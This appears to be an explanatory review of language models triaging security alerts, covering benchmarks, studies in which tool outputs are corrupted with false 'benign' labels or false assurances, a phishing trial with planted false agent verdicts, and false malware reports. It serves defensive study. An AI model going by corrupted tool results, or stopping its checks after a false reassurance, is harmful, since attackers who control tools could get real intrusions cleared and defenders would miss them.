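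Newer models judge alerts well when someone else has selected the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) gave models an alert and the relevant recording of network traffic. On one dataset, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised all 50 real attacks and cleared 46 of the 50 false alerts, while GPT-5 recognised 48 attacks and cleared all 50 false alerts. On a second dataset, which had only five attacks, each model recognised four.

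Newer models are also more persistent. In longer investigations, GPT-4o gave up on 25.8% of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts. GPT-5 gave up on 0.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 1.6%. This suggests the two newer models would be less likely than GPT-4.1 to stop after an empty search, although Jajodia and colleagues didn't test alerts where the agent had to find the evidence itself.

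Two recent benchmarks of full investigations report very different results. In *LEGION* (2026), agents built on frontier models reported 91% to 96% of the expected findings and uncovered 89% to 97% of the attack events. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied which logs were available and how long they were kept. Its eleven models gathered sufficient evidence for only 44.3% of the attack actions that the remaining logs could have revealed, and the records cited in their reports supported just 25.0%. The two benchmarks used different attacks and models, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of missing logs. Both measure how much of an attack an agent reconstructs, and an agent could miss many details and still escalate the alert.

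### When the tools are wrong

So far, the tools have returned accurate records, though sometimes too few. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, the study of models that classify network traffic using results from several tools, tested the effect of false results. The researchers corrupted up to three of the four detectors so that those detectors reported every attack as "benign".

One corrupted detector reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 64–72%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 50–54%. When the models failed to answer correctly, they mostly abstained and seldom adopted the false label. With three corrupted detectors, accuracy was at most 8%, and the models adopted the false label in 39–52% of cases. Their explanations usually cited the number of tools that agreed, which an attacker who controls several tools can change.

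Llama also had trouble when uncorrupted detectors disagreed, abstaining on 63% of 300 such pieces of traffic. A simple vote that gave more weight to the more accurate detectors was right at least 99% of the time.

When three detectors were corrupted, adding the uncorrupted check against known examples raised accuracy to between 84% and 88%. But when some of those examples had wrong labels, the system sometimes overruled four correct detectors. A fixed rule using the same check matched or beat the models except when three detectors were corrupted.

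In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that models check a tool's warnings more carefully than its reassurances. They gave eleven model configurations C and C++ functions to search for vulnerabilities, along with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. They replaced some true notes with false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or with false alarms that an existing check was missing or ineffective.

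False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions detected from 75% to 64% for deepseek-chat, and by 19 percentage points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. It could usually refute a false assurance but often didn't check. Liu and Gao suggest that the model tends to stop looking after an assurance, whereas a warning gives it something to look for. An empty log search may likewise lead an alert-investigating agent to stop looking.

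Rewording the prompt was not a reliable fix. Presenting assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate by 18 points on the first set of functions but by only 8 points on a new set, and the smaller gain could be chance. Checking each note in a separate call, then showing the model which claims the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. Unlike most of Self-Refine's reviews, this check compared a specific claim with the original source.

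## What wrong verdicts cost and how far analysts rely on them

Suppose a company's monitoring tools raise 10,000 alerts, 100 of them from real attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 95 attacks and 495 harmless alerts, and misses five attacks. Analysts therefore receive 590 alerts. With a 1% false positive rate, they would receive 194.

How much working time this takes depends on how long each review lasts. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) timed themselves on eight real tickets from a university SOC and averaged 13.1 minutes per ticket without a model's help.

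| | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts to review | 590 | 194 |
| Hours of review | 129 | 42 |
| Hours spent on false alarms | 108 | 22 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 5 |

Reviewing all 10,000 alerts by hand would take about 2,180 hours, so even the noisier detector removes 94% of the work. But reducing false alarms usually lowers recall. If the stricter setting caught only 85 attacks, the team would save 89 hours and miss ten more attacks. The stricter setting would then be the better choice only if catching an attack is worth less than about nine hours of an analyst's time.

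Dismissing a real attack nearly always does more harm than raising a false alarm, which an analyst can review and close in a few minutes. When a detector dismisses an attack, the attacker stays in the network, and the damage can grow until somebody notices in another way.

False alarms do more harm if the detector acts on them without review. One analyst interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) wasn't worried about wrongly locked accounts, since an administrator can unlock them the next day. A manager in the same study pointed out that isolating a critical server disrupts the business.

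A language model can also shorten each review. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to search logs, look up addresses and draft a report. With it, the average review time fell from 13.1 to 8.5 minutes, which would cut the 129 hours to 83.

The size of that saving is uncertain. Banstola and colleagues handled every ticket twice, so they already knew the case the second time. On the four tickets where they used the assistant first, it saved almost no time (10.0 minutes with it, 10.4 without). Comparing only first attempts gives 10.0 minutes with the assistant and 15.9 without, but the two figures come from different tickets. The researchers were also testing their own tool, as they acknowledge.

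### Following bad advice and failing to look

Human-factors researchers studied how people work with automated aids, for example in aviation, long before language models existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in such settings both acted on incorrect advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag. In the standard terms, which Liu and Gao summarise, following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the aid gave no warning is an error of omission.

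An analyst who closes a phishing e-mail because the model labelled it harmless makes an error of commission. Workflows often cause errors of omission too, because analysts never open the alerts a detector has closed.

The same literature describes the opposite problem, disuse, in which people stop relying on an aid, often because of its false alarms. In the queue of 590 alerts, 84% of the flags are false, so an analyst could easily get into the habit of dismissing them. Language models may add to this problem when they rank alerts by urgency. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 alerts. Some found most of the high-severity alerts, but all had low precision when assigning priorities.

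Laboratory evidence on over-reliance is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while over-reliance was much weaker or absent among experts doing tasks similar to their usual work. Professional security analysts might therefore be fairly resistant to it.

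### An experiment with false verdicts

Few studies have directly tested how far analysts rely on these verdicts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little empirical work on how trust signals change analysts' decisions. The best available test is Bono's randomised trial of Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent.

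In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the most suspicious e-mails first. A control group saw the e-mails in random order with no mention of AI. A third group saw the e-mails in the agent's order but without its verdicts.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 e-mails in the collection, so Bono added two false verdicts to each queue. One labelled a phishing e-mail "not malicious", and the other labelled a harmless e-mail "malicious". The table shows how often analysts misjudged each type of e-mail.

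| Agent's verdict | Wrong, verdict shown | Wrong, control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | 12% | 18% | 0.367 |
| Correct "not malicious" | 14% | 35% | 0.009 |
| False "malicious" | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| False "not malicious" | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

A false reassurance nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the phishing e-mail. False warnings had no significant effect, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect of up to about 25 percentage points.

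The analysts had good reason to trust the agent's reassurances more than its alarms, because Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, against 80% of its "malicious" ones. Trusting the reassurances also prevented about four false alarms per queue and added 0.29 misses. That is a good trade if a miss does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. The experiment's scoring gave four points for recognising a malicious e-mail and one for recognising a harmless one, so relying on the agent was sensible. It might not be in a real SOC, where a miss may do far more harm.

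Some of the effect could come from the order of the e-mails. Analysts who saw the verdicts always read the falsely cleared e-mail after the suspicious ones, when they may have been tired or expecting only harmless mail. Comparing them with the third group, which had the same order, would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but for this result Bono compares them only with the control group.

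### Should anyone read what the agent closed?

Outside the trial, analysts review only the e-mails that the agent leaves open. Bono estimates that this lets them find 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute when the agent makes no mistakes. About 83% of that gain comes from skipping the harmless e-mails.

Bono also concludes that the gain comes without any loss of protection, which is too strong. With an agent that has 80% precision and recall, close to Microsoft's internal measurements, average recall was 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show there was no loss.

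Analysts caught 54% of the phishing e-mails that the agent had falsely cleared, although Bono sees little point in having them check closed e-mails because they tend to agree with the agent. If employees reported 1,000 e-mails, 118 of them malicious (the share in Bono's collection), an agent with 80% precision and recall would close 882, including 24 malicious ones. Analysts in the trial spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless e-mail. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.) At that rate, checking all 882 would take about 26 hours, catch 13 more phishing e-mails and raise about 120 false alarms.

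Two hours is too long to spend on each phishing e-mail if most of them are crude scams, but it is worth spending if one would have given an attacker an executive's password.

### When a justification helps

Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent reason makes a verdict seem better supported than it is. But research cited by Liu and Gao found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone.

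Two of Bono's examples show that the agent's explanation is easier to check when it calls an e-mail malicious than when it calls one harmless. In the first, the agent calls an e-mail malicious because it contains a fake DocuSign notification with a link to an unrelated domain. An analyst can check that by looking at the link. In the second, the agent calls an e-mail harmless because it found no evidence of phishing and the content looked like ordinary marketing. To verify that nothing is wrong, the analyst has to examine the whole e-mail, which is the original task.

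This may be another reason the false reassurances were so effective. Bono wrote them by borrowing explanations from harmless e-mails of a similar kind and made sure no detail obviously clashed with the phishing e-mail. A badly fitting explanation might have given the mistake away.

In one case at the university SOC, the assistant labelled some web traffic malicious because an alert mentioned a database attack using the REVERSE function and VirusTotal had detections for the sender. It recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, which was a request for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name. The assistant then changed its verdict to a likely false positive. If the assistant's report had shown the request next to the claim, the analyst could have spotted the mistake without prompting it again.

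### What practitioners delegate and check

In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts written on Reddit's cybersecurity forums between December 2022 and September 2025. They couldn't verify who the posters were, and Reddit users may be keener on new technology than other security staff.

Posters discussed triage and incident response more than any other use. But those who had adopted a tool mentioned writing scripts and queries (28%) or reports (26%) more often than triage (18%). Only five posts described tools handling routine tasks fully autonomously. Of the 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative, mostly because of invented answers.

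Analysts give conflicting reports of how these tools affect their workload. One claimed to have cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two. Another complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. A third was delighted that a tool had reduced half a million events a month to between one and three relevant alerts a day. An analyst in that position can see that there are fewer alerts, but not whether the tool has discarded a real attack.

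Thurner and colleagues interviewed seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who test defences by attacking them) and six managers or security chiefs. The 25 participants came from 17 organisations, and all had used language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026, so the early participants were describing considerably weaker models than today's.

These practitioners used models mainly for language work, such as drafting reports and summarising news about threats. Most wanted a person to make the important decisions. Exceptions included a company with more than 150,000 employees that used a model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places in a short time.

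Most participants favoured checking a model's output before acting on it, and some described experienced colleagues doing so. But a few admitted they didn't always check. One manager expected reviews to disappear gradually, because when the tool works well, people skip one review to make things easier and then skip the next. Participants also blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and persuasive wrong explanations.

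Participants rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above hallucination, because it could lead to missed attacks. One security chief summed up the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The researchers had included over-reliance in a list of five risks for participants to rate, which may have made it more prominent. The interviews record what participants believe and can't show how often models or analysts are wrong.

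Most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms. That makes sense for a single alert, but it also gives reviewers more alerts to check. If a more cautious setting raised the false positive rate from 1% to 5%, reviewers in the opening example would have three times as many alerts. Participants themselves said that time pressure makes people accept a model's answer unchecked.

Perhaps only experts can reliably notice a model's mistakes, but junior analysts are often the ones who find it most useful. Nath and colleagues add that analysts usually gain this expertise through the entry-level work that companies now want to automate.

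### Legitimate software labelled as malware

FastAPI is a widely used Python framework for web services. In May 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026), a record in a public database that security tools consult, wrongly listed version 0.136.3 as malicious. The report came from Amazon Inspector, Amazon's vulnerability scanner. It cited a new, undocumented optional dependency called fastar and said that whoever controlled fastar could run code on many users' machines. The report treated a possible risk as evidence of an attack, a mistake that agent-skill scanners also often made.

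OSV withdrew this and 156 other reports on 26 May. According to daily.dev's *OSV Withdraws 157 Malware Reports*, an automated pipeline had been copying Amazon's reports into the database without human validation. Security scanners and build systems picked them up, and maintainers had to prove their packages were clean. Amazon Web Services had earlier written that maintainers at the Open Source Security Foundation, which backs the database, rigorously reviewed Amazon's reports before accepting them. Each side may have thought the other was checking, which would explain how so many errors got through.

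The FastAPI record gives 23 May as its publication date, but OSV's raw data shows that it was imported on 26 May, about seven hours before it was withdrawn. The false report may therefore have circulated for hours rather than days.

It's plausible that a language model wrote this verdict, because AWS described one Inspector rule from October 2025 as "paired with AI", but this hasn't been established. It's also unclear whether every withdrawn report was wrong. The OpenSourceMalware Show's *OSV false positives, Crowdstrike takedown of Glassworm infra* mentions a community dispute about this. If some of the reports were right, the mass withdrawal removed warnings about real malware.

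Human involvement doesn't always prevent such errors. In February 2025 Microsoft removed Material Theme, a colour scheme for its code editor VS Code with nearly four million installations, and banned its developer. Two researchers had flagged the theme using an AI model, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's *Microsoft Restores VS Code Themes After False Positive Security Scan*. Koi's analysis, *A Wolf in Dark Mode*, then found "multiple red flags". The suspicious code turned out to be an old, harmless build script. Microsoft restored the theme two weeks later and apologised, according to SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious*.

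Incidents in which a model wrongly cleared an attack are harder to document. Developers complain when their software disappears, but attackers have no reason to report malware that gets through. Even after a breach, the public may never learn that a model had closed the first alert. The malware with planted text that Schneier describes isn't a confirmed case of a model clearing an attack.

### Deciding first and auditing closed alerts

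One remedy from human-factors research is to have people decide before they see the machine's recommendation. Liu and Gao cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The control group in Bono's trial roughly indicates how analysts would decide on their own. They missed far fewer of the falsely cleared e-mails but wrongly flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless ones. Seeing the agent's verdict afterwards could lead analysts to correct many of those false alarms, but also to drop correct suspicions. Bono didn't test this two-step procedure.

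Deciding first also loses much of the time that an assistant saves, because the analyst has to investigate without it. A team could reserve this practice for alerts where a miss would be especially harmful, such as those about administrator accounts. It could also log each first decision and any later change. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) recorded such reversals automatically in a study of alert triage. The team could then compare the reversals with how each alert turned out to see whether the model's explanations were improving its analysts' decisions.

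Neither measure helps with alerts that the detector closes without anyone seeing them. For those, a team has to audit a sample. In the opening example, the detector with the 5% false positive rate closed 9,410 alerts, including five attacks. Reviewing a random sample of 500 would take 109 hours, and the sample would have only a 24% chance of containing any of the five attacks.

But if the detector had missed 60 of the 100 attacks, the same sample would contain about three attacks on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. That miss rate is within the range of the GPT-4.1 agents that dismissed so many web scans. A random audit is thus a reasonable way to discover that a detector is failing badly, but a poor way to find a particular missed attack. Sampling more heavily from alerts with borderline scores or alerts about important systems should find more attacks for the same effort, though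 it would miss those the detector confidently cleared.

Auditors shouldn't see the original verdict. If they behaved like the analysts in Bono's trial, they would recognise 54% of the missed attacks if they saw the verdict and 83% if they didn't, so showing verdicts would make the detector look much safer than it is. Hiding verdicts would also produce more false alarms, so a second person should confirm each miss an auditor reports.

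Teams can occasionally test their reviewers with Bono's method, which attaches a false "not malicious" verdict to a known phishing e-mail. If reviewers caught fewer of these e-mails over time, that would be a sign that they had stopped checking the verdicts.

Shared malware databases need an earlier check, since one wrong entry can stop software builds at thousands of companies. A person could confirm any report about a very popular package before the database distributes it. The delay could do harm if the package really is compromised, so the database could meanwhile publish the report as an unconfirmed warning, which security tools would show to users without blocking the package.
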